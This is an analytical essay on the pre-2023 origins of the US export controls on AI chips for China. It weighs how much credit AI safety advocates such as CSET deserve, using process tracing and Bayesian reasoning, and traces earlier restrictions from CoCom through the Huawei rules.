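# The pre-2023 origins of US AI chip export controls, and how much credit AI safety advocates deserve for security-framed AI policy

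## What the October 2022 chip controls did and why credit for them is disputed

On 7 October 2022 the United States cut China off from the most advanced chips for artificial intelligence and from much of the machinery needed to make them. It used export controls, which require companies to get a government licence, often refused, before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces such controls, issued the rule. Later that month Sheehan (2022), in *Biden's Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet*, judged it the most substantial step the US government had yet taken to undermine Chinese technology.

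Who deserves the credit or blame is disputed. Jacob Davis, writing in the socialist magazine Jacobin, traced the rule to people who fear that advanced AI could end or permanently damage civilisation (*Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China*, 2023). His *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024), in the same magazine, was blunter, saying the controls gave every sign of careful direction by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank. The charge also comes from the right, in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), which drew on government records about officials who had come from CSET.

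Both outlets point to the effective altruism movement and to money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to it. Effective altruists try to use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good, and many of them rank preventing an AI catastrophe among their top priorities. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, provided almost all of CSET's funding. Most of the foundation's own money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

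The opposing argument is that the policy was coming anyway. Sheehan's history of the rule doesn't mention think tanks. He describes more than four years in which the US government restricted China's chip supply, found loopholes, and closed them with broader restrictions. On that reading, rivalry with China and the military's interest in AI would have produced this rule and much of the later AI policy justified by national security, regardless of what philanthropists worried about AI did.

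The rule supports that argument because of its timing. It came out weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and before most of the lobbying by groups concerned with AI risk. If Washington was already taking drastic steps on AI in the name of security, those groups seem unnecessary to explain security-framed AI policy. But several of the officials who prepared the rule had come from CSET, so AI safety advocates may already have influenced policy before most of that lobbying began.

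### Chips, fabs and compute

A chip, or integrated circuit, is a small piece of silicon carrying billions of transistors, the switches that let it calculate or store data. Nvidia and AMD, the American firms behind the chips at issue, design them but do not make them. Chips are made in fabrication plants, or fabs, such as TSMC's in Taiwan, where specialised machines build up the design layer by layer on a disc of silicon. Few firms can build these machines. According to Rasser and Wolf (2022), in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls*, Dutch, Japanese and American companies supply 90 percent of the world's advanced ones.

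Compute is the amount of calculation available to train or run an AI system. Training means feeding a model large quantities of data and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs improve. Each adjustment is simple arithmetic, and most of it can run in parallel, which suits the graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip originally developed for drawing images on a screen. One GPU is far too slow for a large model, so developers connect large numbers of them. How fast the chips exchange data then matters about as much as the speed of each chip.

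Rasser and Wolf cite a trend in which the compute for a model's final training run doubled roughly every ten months. China had no good domestic source of that compute. Nvidia accounted for 95 percent of AI chip sales there, according to an estimate in *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an October 2022 analysis by Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The American advantage, according to Axios' *How the U.S. is trying to stay ahead of China* (2023), is that the best training chips come from US designers and from factories that use allied countries' tools.

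### What the rule restricted

The Bureau of Industry and Security published the full text of the controls, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, on 13 October (volume 87, page 62186). The text is long and technical, and its parts depend on one another.

The best-known part of the controls required exporters to get a licence before sending China any AI chip above a performance threshold, or any computer containing one. BIS announced a "presumption of denial" for most applications, which made the requirement a ban in practice. According to Allen, a chip met the threshold if it could perform at least 300 trillion operations per second and connect to other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The second condition exempted chips for games consoles, which can be very fast but work alone. It also allowed Nvidia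 to sell modified chips, the A800 and H800, in China until BIS revised the rule a year later.

The chip limits applied to all of China, including American companies with data centres there. Older controls had mostly targeted particular buyers or military uses.

BIS put certain advanced chipmaking machines on its control list. It also required a licence for any item under US export jurisdiction, even an ordinary one, if the exporter knew that it would go to a Chinese fab making chips beyond set limits. For logic chips, which do calculations, the limit was the 16/14 nanometre generation or anything more advanced. A smaller number means a newer generation, with more transistors in the same space. For memory chips, the limits were 18 nanometres or less for DRAM, which is short-term memory, and 128 layers or more for NAND, which keeps data when the power is off. Intel had begun mass production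 at 14 nanometres in 2014, and Allen notes that SMIC, China's most advanced maker of logic chips, reached it only in 2022. The logic limit therefore covered chips that China could already make. BIS also restricted American parts and know-how that Chinese firms could use to build their own chipmaking machines.

The controls applied to people as well as goods. "US persons", meaning citizens, permanent residents, anyone living in the US and US companies, now needed a licence to support advanced chip production in China, even if the goods involved were foreign and otherwise outside American law. Sheehan reports that leading equipment firms had to stop servicing machines in Chinese fabs, and that many of those machines need maintenance every couple of days.

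A separate control on supercomputers depended on what a shipment was for. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system capable of 100 petaflops in double precision, or 200 in single precision, within 41,600 cubic feet; a petaflop is a million billion calculations per second. Anyone shipping a controlled chip or component needed a licence if they knew it was bound for such a machine in China.

The rule also singled out 28 Chinese organisations, including the National University of Defense Technology, seven national supercomputing centres, and the surveillance and AI firms SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek. Between 2015 and 2021, BIS had already added all 28 to the Entity List, its register of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. The 2022 rule extended the licence requirement for them to many goods made outside the United States.

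That extension works through the foreign direct product rule, which applies US controls to goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. Suppose a fab in Taiwan uses American machines to make an Nvidia chip, which is then shipped straight to Shanghai. The seller needs a US licence if it knows the chip is going to China, even though the chip never enters the United States. Every fab in the world uses at least some US equipment, as Rasser and Wolf point out, so every such GPU came under US control. BIS wrote versions of this provision for advanced chips, for supercomputers and for the 28 organisations. According to Sheehan, it did not extend the ban on chipmaking machines in the same way, and Rasser and Wolf warned that Japanese and Dutch firms could supply substitutes within months. Much of the later diplomacy aimed to close that gap.

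BIS put all this into force in stages on 7, 12 and 21 October and invited public comments only after the fact. It justified skipping the usual notice period for the equipment controls by citing an "urgent need" to counter China's actions.

### The official reasons

BIS gave three main grounds for the controls. It said China was using advanced computing to design and test weapons, including nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It also said China was using AI to make military decisions, planning and logistics faster and more accurate, and to improve autonomous systems for tasks such as radar and jamming. Finally, it said China was using AI to monitor and track its citizens without regard for human rights.

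BIS justified including civilian buyers by pointing to military-civil fusion, China's policy of removing barriers between its commercial and defence industries. It argued that the policy makes it hard for exporters to tell which goods will end up in a weapons programme. Allen cites the example of Intel's high-end Xeon processors, which the Obama administration stopped the company from selling to Chinese military supercomputer centres in 2015. The National University of Defense Technology kept buying the chips through shell companies and building machines with them. If a ban on military buyers is evaded this easily, a government must either tolerate the evasion or block sales to civilian buyers too, and according to Allen, the Biden administration chose to block them.

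Three weeks before the rule, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan described a wider aim in a speech to a technology summit on 16 September (Sullivan 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). He said that the United States used to work on a "sliding scale" and was content to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. For foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he said, it must now "maintain as large of a lead as possible." He also said that the technology sanctions on Russia earlier that year had shown that export controls could impose costs on an adversary as well as prevent harm.

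The reasons in the speech and the rule differ slightly. BIS justified the controls by particular military and police uses. Sullivan wanted the largest possible lead in the technology itself, which on his account is valuable even when no weapon is involved. A limit that pushes Chinese fabs backwards fits his aim at least as well as BIS's narrower one.

Neither justification includes risks from AI itself, such as a system escaping human control. That omission is weak evidence of what officials were worried about, because BIS has to defend its controls on grounds of national security or foreign policy, and an official with other worries would have had to write in the same terms.

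### Dates from 2015 to 2026

- 2015: The Obama administration blocks Intel's sales to Chinese military supercomputer centres.
- 2018: Washington persuades the Dutch government not to license ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines for China. In August President Trump signs the Export Control Reform Act, the legal basis of the 2022 rule.
- 2019: The Trump administration puts the telecoms company Huawei on the Entity List.
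- 2020: It turns the foreign direct product rule on Huawei and adds SMIC to the Entity List, as The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) recounts.
- 2021: The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body that Congress set up, recommends chip controls on China. CSET alumni take posts in the Biden administration.
- August 2022: Officials privately tell Nvidia that its A100 and H100 chips need a licence for China. Fortune (2022) reports the orders to Nvidia and AMD on 1 September.
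- 16 September 2022: Sullivan gives his speech.
- 7 October 2022: BIS issues the rule.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT, which The Wire China's *The AI Lockout* (2023) describes as a wake-up call to the public about AI.
- January 2023: The Netherlands and Japan agree to follow the US lead on equipment.
- October 2023: BIS tightens the controls and bans the A800 and H800. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) again gives China's military modernisation as the target.
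- December 2024: BIS restricts high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need.
- January 2025: In its last days the Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide framework for chip sales that, as Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains, would limit large computing clusters in a middle tier of countries.
- 2025: The second Trump administration rescinds the Diffusion Rule, though not the 2022 controls. In August it lets Nvidia and AMD sell China the H20 and MI308 chips in return for a 15 percent cut.
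- January 2026: The administration moves to case-by-case licensing for some advanced chips, according to CEPA's *US Chips and China*. PYMNTS lists the conditions on Nvidia's H200: volume caps, domestic testing and a 25 percent tariff.
- April 2026: Esposito and Sergi (2026), in *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*, describe a standoff between Congress, the White House and the chip industry where there had been a bipartisan consensus.
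- June 2026: Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions*, calls the administration's approach less aggressive than its predecessor's.

### Two groups of advocates

Much of the dispute over credit depends on who counts as a safety advocate. Here, safety advocates are people and organisations whose policy work is motivated mainly by concern about severe risks from advanced AI, including those funded for that reason. China-competition advocates want technology restrictions mainly to keep an American advantage over China, whatever they think of AI risk. The two groups often ask for the same policies. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, national security hawks and effective altruists both tend to defend export controls as a way to limit China's military use of AI.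 Open Philanthropy later funded work on enforcement at the Institute for Security and Technology, according to the institute's *IST Launching AI Chip Export Control Initiative with Support from Open Philanthropy*.

China-competition advocates can accept worse relations with Beijing in exchange for a lead, but safety advocates see a hostile race as one of the dangers, because it gives both countries a reason to cut corners. Effective altruists debated this publicly under *[Linkpost] Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China*, a 2023 forum thread about Davis's first article. One commenter rejected most of what Davis wrote about economic damage, but agreed that CSET had been a major contributor to the controls and found the rise in tension "fairly concerning". The commenter thought that whether CSET's part had been good or bad probably depended on one's views about existential risk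 from AI. *Explaining all the US semiconductor export controls*, a primer for the same readership, reports "a lot of confused attitudes" to the restrictions among people who care about AI safety.

Some of the most important people are hard to classify as either AI safety advocates or advocates of US leadership in AI. Davis listed Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, among the longtermists, people who treat the far future as a key moral priority. Commenters in the thread objected that Schmidt sees AI much as an earlier generation saw the nuclear bomb, as something dangerous that America should build first. Others replied that he had funded effective altruist projects and warned publicly of existential risk. His classification affects how much credit safety advocates get, because he chaired the commission that recommended chip controls in 2021. Ben Buchanan, who went from CSET to the White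 House and helped design the rule, told the Washington Examiner that he had spent his whole career trying to ensure both that the United States rather than China leads in AI and that the technology is safe. By his own description he belongs to both groups, so we can't tell from his support which aim produced the rule.

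## How a shared cause can mislead, and how process tracing tests for influence

CSET alumni helped prepare the October 2022 rule, but this doesn't prove that CSET's funding produced it, because their involvement and the rule could both have resulted from something else.

Rivalry with China and the military's demand for AI lead to security-framed policy, because a government that fears China's army will try to restrict what that army can buy. They also bring safety-minded experts into government, because officials worried about Chinese AI need people who understand chips and machine learning, and funders concerned about AI risk had paid to train some of them. The dispute is over whether the experts also influenced the policy. Even if they had no influence, the number of experts and the amount of security-framed policy would still increase together when rivalry did. Rivalry is then a confound,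 a third factor that drives both a supposed cause and its supposed effect.

Rivalry can make experts seem to have a large influence on policy even when they have none. Suppose, for illustration, that rivalry is high in half of all years. In those years, the government hires safety-trained experts with probability 0.8 and, independently, adopts a security-framed AI policy with probability 0.8. In calm years, both probabilities are 0.2. The policy then appears in 68 percent of the years with experts in government and 32 percent of the years without them.

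With enough data, a statistician could compare years with the same level of rivalry. In tense years the policy rate is 80 percent with or without the experts, so the gap disappears. This comparison is impossible for the chip controls because the October 2022 decision is a single case.

The diagram may also need an arrow from the experts back to rivalry. A think tank that publishes research on Chinese AI can make officials more worried about it. If CSET did that, holding rivalry constant would remove some of CSET's real influence along with the confound. Also, without safety-funded candidates, the White House would presumably have hired other people, some of whom might have written much the same rule.

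### Additional influence on four outcomes

The quantity in dispute is the difference that advocates made compared with the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without them:

additional influence = P(policy with advocates) − P(policy without advocates)

Both terms are probabilities as they stood before anyone knew the result. The second can't be observed, so any value for it is an estimate.

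Advocates might affect whether and when a policy happens, how broad it is, or its detailed design. Their influence may be very different for each, as in the table below, where every number is invented.

| Outcome | With advocates | Without advocates | Additional influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether: some major new limit on AI chips for China by the end of 2024 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| When: such a limit by October 2022 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
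| Breadth: a limit by the end of 2024 that covers all of China, not only named buyers | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Design: a limit by the end of 2024 that uses the speed of connections between chips | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 |

On these numbers, the claims that chip controls were coming anyway and that advocates greatly changed them are both almost right. The first is about whether there would be a rule, and the second is about how broad it would be.

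To assign credit after the event, we count only the imagined worlds in which a limit arrived, because we now know that one did. We assume that advocates never made a policy less likely. In the first row, a limit arrives in 95 of 100 worlds with advocates, and in 90 of those it would have arrived without them. The chance that advocates made the difference is therefore 5 in 95, or about 5 percent. For a countrywide limit, it is 40 in 70, or 57 percent. Political scientists Macartan Humphreys and Alan Jacobs borrow medical terms for this distinction, calling a case "destined" if the outcome would occur with or without the treatment and "beneficial" if it occurs only with the treatment. *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing* (Fairfield and Charman, 2017) points out that nobody can observe which type a case is.

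A claim about advocates' influence should also specify which advocates are absent from the counterfactual. Suppose a rule had a 0.9 chance of being adopted if safety advocates, China-competition advocates, or both pushed for it, and a 0.4 chance if neither did. Removing either group alone would leave the chance at 0.9, so neither group has any additional influence, but removing both would lower it by 0.5. A critic who blames "advocates" and a defender who says that safety advocates made no difference could therefore both be correct.

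### The contaminated baseline

If safety-funded experts were already in government before 2023, US policy from that period is a flawed baseline for estimating what would have happened without AI safety advocates. The period is an obvious choice because most of the lobbying had yet to begin, but the baseline would already include some of the influence it is used to measure.

Suppose the probability of a security-framed policy was 0.7 before 2023 and is 0.9 now, but would be only 0.4 now if advocates had never acted. Subtracting the earlier probability from the current one credits advocates with 0.2, but their full effect is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. The subtraction misses the other 0.3 because it leaves out anything advocates contributed to the pre-2023 level. These numbers are also invented, but the argument from the rule's timing risks the same error.

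The subtraction can also give advocates too much credit. ChatGPT, worsening relations with Beijing and new military uses of AI could all have made policy more likely after 2022 without any lobbying. If they would have raised the probability without advocates to 0.85 by now, the advocates' full effect is 0.05, and the before-and-after comparison makes it look four times as large. An early start by advocates is therefore a reason to distrust the baseline, but it doesn't show how much influence they had.

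Scholars of lobbying in Brussels face the same problem. In *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, Dür (2008) imagines a researcher who watches a European Commission proposal become law with hardly any lobbying. She may conclude that interest groups were ineffective, when they had shaped the text before the Commission approved it and had no need to lobby afterwards.

Groups can also influence who gets to decide, which some measures miss. Dür describes a study of 15 Commission proposals in which Schneider and Baltz scored a group's influence by how much closer a national position moved to the group's ideal between the lead ministry's initial stance and the final one. If the ministry agrees with the group from the start, the group scores zero. A think tank whose own researchers became the officials in charge would therefore score zero if those officials already shared its position.

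### Four tests for evidence

Process tracing looks closely at one decision instead of comparing periods. It tests a causal claim by checking whether each step the claim implies left the evidence we would expect. The test needs a specific claim and a specific competing explanation. Here, the claim could be that without safety advocates, the October 2022 rule would have covered fewer buyers instead of all of China. The competing explanation is that senior officials had already chosen that scope because of rivalry with China, and hired whoever could turn it into a workable rule.

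Much of the literature sorts evidence using four tests, which Fairfield and Charman attribute to the political scientist Stephen Van Evera. Andrew Bennett, David Collier and others kept these tests central to their work. The tests differ in how much a researcher learns from finding a piece of evidence and how much from not finding it.

A straw-in-the-wind test shifts the odds only slightly, whether a claim passes or fails. The claim that safety advocates influenced the rule passes one such test if people who worked on it had previously held jobs at safety-funded think tanks, and fails if none had. But the rival account also predicts these hires, since the government needed experts on Chinese AI and would have looked for them at think tanks that studied it. Testimony in favour of chip controls is weak evidence for a similar reason if hawks with no interest in AI risk were recommending them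 at the same time.

A hoop test is one that a claim must pass to remain plausible. Advocates can't have broadened the rule unless they reached the people writing it before its scope was settled. If a countrywide draft existed before anyone from a safety-funded organisation took a government post, testified or submitted a paper, that would cast serious doubt on the claim and strongly support the rival explanation. Passing the test proves much less. CSET alumni took posts the year before the rule, which was early enough to pass, but many other officials had the same opportunity to influence it.

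A smoking-gun test requires evidence that would be very surprising if the claim were false. Government emails would pass if they included a draft rule aimed only at military buyers, a note from a former think-tank researcher arguing that the rule should cover all of China, and a second draft that copied the note's wording. Testimony could also pass if an unusual technical limit appeared first in an advocate's statement to Congress and later, with the same figures, in the rule. Failing the test weakens the claim only slightly, because officials seldom publish their drafts and informal conversations leave no written record.

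Even those emails would show only that a person from a safety-funded organisation had influence. That person might have wanted a broad rule purely to keep America ahead. To test whether concern about AI risk motivated them, a researcher could check whether they also pressed for measures that someone concerned only with competition would have less reason to want, such as safety tests for American models.

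A doubly decisive test would both confirm the claim and eliminate its rivals. Meeting minutes might do this if they showed senior officials rejecting a countrywide rule, an adviser with safety funding changing their minds, and nobody else arguing for it. Historians almost never get such a document, but they can sometimes approach the same result by combining weaker evidence, for example if records showed that the Pentagon and hawks in Congress had asked for something narrower and the emails about the drafts also came to light.

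### A worked update

Fairfield and Charman would drop the four labels. In their view evidence supports one explanation over another by degree, and sorting it into types adds nothing. They ask how probable the evidence is if each explanation is true, then use Bayes' rule to revise the odds:

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = P(H₁) / P(H₂) × P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)

H₁ and H₂ are the rival explanations, and E is the evidence. The left side is the odds after seeing E. The right side is the odds before seeing E, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable E is under H₁ than under H₂.

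For simplicity, we assume that either the claim above (H₁) or its rival (H₂) is true, but not both. Their starting probabilities, 0.3 and 0.7, are invented. The evidence is the imagined set of emails in which an adviser's note changes the draft. Even if H₁ is true, such emails may never have existed or become public, so we assume a 0.2 probability of finding them. If H₂ is true, they would be a strange accident, so we assume a probability of 0.02. The likelihood ratio is therefore 10, which moves the odds from 3:7 to 30:7 and raises the probability of H₁ from 0.3 to about 0.81.

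Instead of the emails, the evidence might be that an official used to work at CSET. This might have a probability of 0.9 under H₁ and 0.75 under H₂, since the government was hiring such people anyway. The likelihood ratio would then be only 1.2, and the probability of H₁ would rise from 0.3 to 0.34. A reader who thinks the job history is strong evidence for H₁ must believe that it would have been much less likely under H₂. A researcher could check that belief about Washington's hiring by finding out who else was qualified and where they had worked.

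Fairfield and Charman measure the weight of evidence in decibels, as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. On this scale, the emails measure 10 decibels and the job history 0.8. The statistician I. J. Good thought that people can't reliably distinguish degrees of belief finer than about one decibel, so the job history alone makes hardly any noticeable difference. Fairfield and Charman suggest treating 30 decibels, a ratio of a thousand to one, as decisive. By that standard, some supposed smoking guns are weak evidence, such as Bennett's illustration with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.05, which comes to 6 decibels.

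Fairfield and Charman also insist on specific rival explanations, because "H₁ is false" could mean almost anything. Their worked example, in an appendix, involves a claim that something would have happened anyway. In 2005 Chile's right-wing opposition voted to abolish a tax break for wealthy shareholders. One explanation was that President Ricardo Lagos had forced it to do so by making the tax break an issue of inequality during a close election campaign. The alternative was that it would have accepted the reform regardless. Fairfield and Charman split that alternative into three: Chile's institutions encouraged compromise, politicians were following the median voter's material interests, or the opposition's business supporters no longer had much to lose. They then weighed six pieces of evidence, including a right-wing deputy's remark that his side had accepted the reform reluctantly "so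 as not to harm the presidential option". One of their calculations starts from a severe sceptic's view that the Lagos explanation has a probability of 0.0003 percent.

The argument that chip controls were coming anyway should likewise be split into separate explanations. If officials were simply closing one loophole after another, as in Sheehan's history, their drafts should respond to particular evasions, such as the shell companies that kept buying Intel processors. If the armed forces wanted the rule, there should be requests from the Pentagon. If China-competition advocates drove it, there should be evidence that they pressed for a countrywide ban before officials agreed to one.

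Evidence is often a statement that someone made. Fairfield and Charman recommend recording it as "source S stated X", because the source might have made the claim even if it were false. For example, an official would probably deny outside influence whether or not it had occurred, so the likelihood ratio for a denial is close to one. Repetition also adds little evidence. If two articles about CSET rely on the same public job histories, we would expect the second to make similar claims once we have read the first.

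All these probabilities are judgements, and Fairfield and Charman admit that assigning numbers to qualitative evidence is fairly arbitrary. The simple version of the method also assumes that only one explanation is true, but rivalry and advocacy may both have contributed. Fairfield and Charman suggest treating mixtures as separate hypotheses, such as "both, but mostly rivalry", though "mostly" is hard to define exactly. Other scholars have doubted whether the method is worth the trouble. Charman, Fairfield and Bennett (2021) defended it in *Understanding Bayesianism*, and Bennett (2022), in *A Seminal Achievement*, repeats Humphreys's remark that researchers have to make these judgements anyway and that Bayesian analysis makes them visible. That seems right for the dispute over the chip rule, though the probabilities are only rough estimates.

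### Why good records may not settle it

Even a full archive could show only what advocates asked for and what they got, not what they would have got without advocating. *Advocacy Evaluation* (2012) makes the related point that counting a group's visits to policymakers or the fact sheets it sends may reveal little about whether anyone's attitudes or actions changed.

The people involved are unreliable witnesses. Teles and Schmitt (2011), in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, warn that all advocates have strong incentives to exaggerate their importance. Officials like to say that they made up their own minds. Dür adds that groups sometimes play down their influence to avoid provoking opponents into organising. A think tank might therefore claim a success to donors and disown it to a hostile journalist. Rivals don't give a neutral account either. In European trade policy, campaign groups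 and business lobbyists complain about each other's power.

Bernhagen, Dür and Marshall compared ways of scoring lobbying success in *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* and found that the choice of method matters too. According to Dür, process tracing tends to find too little influence because private conversations leave gaps in the chain of evidence, which a strict researcher may take as proof that nothing happened. Comparing what groups wanted with what they got tends to find too much, since it is hard to rule out every other reason for the match. He recommends combining methods but concedes that nobody has a rule for what to do when their results conflict.

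Opposing lobbies complicate the comparison further. If the chip industry was pushing for a weaker rule, advocates who merely kept it from getting weaker would have had influence without visibly changing the rule. Researchers also disagree about how much influence a success shows. Dür cites a case study of an oil companies' forum that helped to prevent a European compensation fund for oil pollution. Its author judged the forum not particularly influential because it affected only technical questions. Dür objects that the forum got what it wanted. The disagreement matters for chip controls because they consist largely of technical questions, and a small change to a threshold can decide which products a company may sell.

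Advocates also choose their causes. A sensible organisation works on policies it has a chance of winning, so its successes will include some that were already likely to be adopted. Teles and Schmitt regard the ability to read the political environment and adapt to it as a mark of a good advocacy group. That ability also makes the group's influence harder to measure, because a group that is good at picking likely successes can have the same record as one that changes policy.

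The effort behind a campaign is also a poor guide to its influence. Teles and Schmitt compare the American campaigns for health care reform and for a cap-and-trade law on carbon emissions, which were both enormous and followed similar strategies. Congress passed health care reform in 2010, but the cap-and-trade bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt think the difference may have been mainly luck. Dür describes a project covering 98 issues in Washington, in which a group's money only weakly predicted its success. Open Philanthropy's large grants to CSET are therefore weak evidence that CSET changed policy. A better test would be whether safety advocates got something they wanted that neither the military nor the China hawks were asking for.

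## Chip restrictions on China before 2021

The United States restricted China's access to computers and chipmaking equipment decades before AI safety advocates had any presence in Washington. The advocates deserve less credit for the October 2022 rule if those restrictions were already heading towards something like it.

### CoCom and the two-generation gap

In 1949 Congress passed the Export Control Act, and the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. Its members, which included most of NATO and Japan, met in Paris to agree on which technologies to withhold from the Soviet bloc. A related body, ChinCom, covered China. The members aimed to keep a military lead, but many of the banned goods, such as computers and telecoms systems, also had civilian uses.

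The lists tended to grow. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, an article on CoCom's lessons for today's controls on China, this was partly because officials couldn't separate the Soviet military from the economy that supplied it. In 1976 the Bucy Report, which became the basis for a Pentagon list of critical technologies, argued for controlling the know-how to design and make products. It recommended limits even on computers for commercial use, on the grounds that widespread computing would improve the Soviets' "cultural preparedness" to exploit advanced technology. BIS made a similar argument in 2022 for restricting civilian buyers in China.

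CoCom disbanded in 1994, and the looser Wassenaar Arrangement followed in 1996. Its members exchange information about sensitive exports, but each decides for itself what to sell, and none can veto another's sales. The arrangement did nothing to keep chipmaking equipment from China. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), a report by Congress's audit agency, the United States was the only member that saw China's purchases of this equipment as a problem.

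GAO wrote that report for Fred Thompson, the senior Republican on the Senate's Governmental Affairs Committee, who was concerned about how quickly China was acquiring modern chipmaking technology. It found that officials tried to keep China at least two generations, or about three to four years, behind the world's best chip factories. No regulation mentioned this target. The Commerce, Defense and State departments denied that it was the goal of US policy, although a senior Commerce official had described the practice to GAO in 2001.

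The target wasn't being met, whatever its status. GAO estimated that China had been seven to ten years behind in 1986 and was two years behind or less by 2002. Officials approved most applications to sell China chipmaking equipment, and the government hadn't completed a study since 1987 of what China could buy elsewhere. GAO recommended a reassessment, with new controls if appropriate, and all three departments disagreed. Thompson's concern led to a critical report but no immediate change in policy.

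The US also restricted computer exports by speed. GAO's *Export Controls*, a separate report from August 2002, describes a rule that required a licence to export any computer above a performance threshold to certain countries, including China, India and Russia. This is the nearest precedent for the 2022 limit on AI chips, because it applied to a whole country and depended on computing speed. But the government kept relaxing the rule as computers improved, and GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) records worries in Congress that this was harming national security.

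Some pressure to relax the limits came from inside the security establishment. Michael Hayden, a former head of the National Security Agency, later recalled arguing that strict limits were undermining the American computer industry, which the agency depended on. The Register's *US govt bans Intel from selling chips to China's supercomputer boffins* (2015) quotes him as saying that the industry's health mattered more than a speed advantage over any one country.

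### The supercomputer ban of 2015

The first of the modern restrictions began in August 2014, when the Commerce Department told Intel that it needed a licence to ship its Xeon and Xeon Phi processors for certain supercomputer projects with Inspur, a Chinese company. Intel applied, and the department refused. On 18 February 2015 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put four Chinese organisations on the Entity List: the National University of Defense Technology and the national supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. The order also stopped sales by Nvidia, whose GPUs were in one of the supercomputers, according to eWeek's *U.S. Blocks Intel From Supplying Chips for Chinese Supercomputers*.

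The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave its reason for the restriction in *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019), which said the university had used American parts in supercomputers "believed to support nuclear explosive simulation" and other military simulations. BIS acted under regulations that dated back to a 1979 statute, which presidents had kept in force through emergency economic powers.

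The End-User Review Committee made the decision. Its members are the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments and sometimes the Treasury. The committee adds an organisation to the list by majority vote but removes one only by unanimous vote, so any single department can block a removal.

The Register had predicted in 2015 that buyers could get round the ban, and the military university did. In a notice on 24 June 2019, BIS reported that the university had been buying goods under another name, using four addresses that were not on the list. BIS responded by adding the alias and the addresses. The same notice also listed the supercomputer maker Sugon, a military-owned computing institute in Wuxi and three chip companies linked to Sugon.

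### ZTE, Fujian Jinhua and the 2018 law

The next restrictions came from disputes over sanctions and trade. In 2016 the Obama administration put the Chinese telecoms company ZTE on the Entity List for sending American goods on to Iran, and took it off in 2017 after a settlement, as Steinfeld recounts in *Chips, China and Choke Points*. In 2018 the Trump administration stopped ZTE from buying American products for violating sanctions on Iran and North Korea. The case greatly affected ZTE, but its official purpose was to enforce American policy towards Iran and North Korea.

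On 30 October 2018 the Commerce Department, under Secretary Wilbur Ross, put Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed company preparing to mass-produce memory chips, on the Entity List. According to the department's *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd* (2018), Jinhua was probably using US-origin technology, and its output threatened the "long term economic viability" of US firms that supplied memory chips for military systems. The department was using a national security power to protect American chipmakers from a competitor, on the grounds that the armed forces depended on those chipmakers.

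Between these two cases, Congress gave export controls a permanent legal basis. President Trump signed the Export Control Reform Act on 13 August 2018 as part of the annual defence bill, and BIS has relied on it ever since. The act lets BIS put rules into force without first publishing a proposal and inviting comments, as agencies usually must. Steinfeld adds that courts tend to defer to the government on national security, so a company has little chance of overturning a control.

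The act also required the Commerce Department to control "emerging and foundational technologies" with possible military or intelligence uses. In November 2018 the department proposed 14 categories of emerging technology, including artificial intelligence, which made AI an official candidate for export controls four years before the 2022 rule. But Saeed (2021), in *The Sino-American Race for Technology Leadership*, points out that the categories covered entire sectors, so nobody could tell which products might be controlled. The department announced its first control on an emerging technology in January 2020, and it was narrow enough to suggest that the final list would be shorter. As of April 2021, when Saeed was writing, the government had imposed only a few such controls, all through procedures other than the 2018 power.

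### How Huawei led to the legal tool of 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put Huawei and 68 of its affiliates outside the United States on the Entity List on 16 May 2019. *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) cites the 2018 act as its authority and gives as its reason a case in which federal prosecutors had charged Huawei with 13 crimes, including supplying Iran without the licence that US sanctions require. In its announcement, the Commerce Department (2019) said that the President supported the listing and gave a wider reason for it, which was to stop foreign companies from using American technology in ways that could harm US security.

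The listing meant that anyone sending Huawei an item "subject to" US export rules needed a licence, which BIS would normally refuse. Those rules covered goods made in America, goods shipped from America and some foreign goods with enough American content. Huawei's chip subsidiary, HiSilicon, was also on the list, but it only designed chips, and TSMC made them in Taiwan. Those chips usually counted as foreign products outside the rules, even if they were made with American machines, so Huawei could still get advanced chips. BIS listed 46 more Huawei affiliates in August 2019, but this did not stop TSMC from supplying HiSilicon.

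In 2020 BIS addressed that gap by extending the foreign direct product rule to more foreign-made goods. Under the version issued in August, a foreign company needed a licence if it used US technology, software or equipment to make an item and the item was going into a Huawei product or was part of a deal involving Huawei. TSMC used American machines, so it could no longer supply HiSilicon without a licence. Ross said the aim was to stop Huawei from working through third parties to "harness U.S. technology" against American interests. BIS also listed another 38 Huawei affiliates that month, bringing the total to 152.

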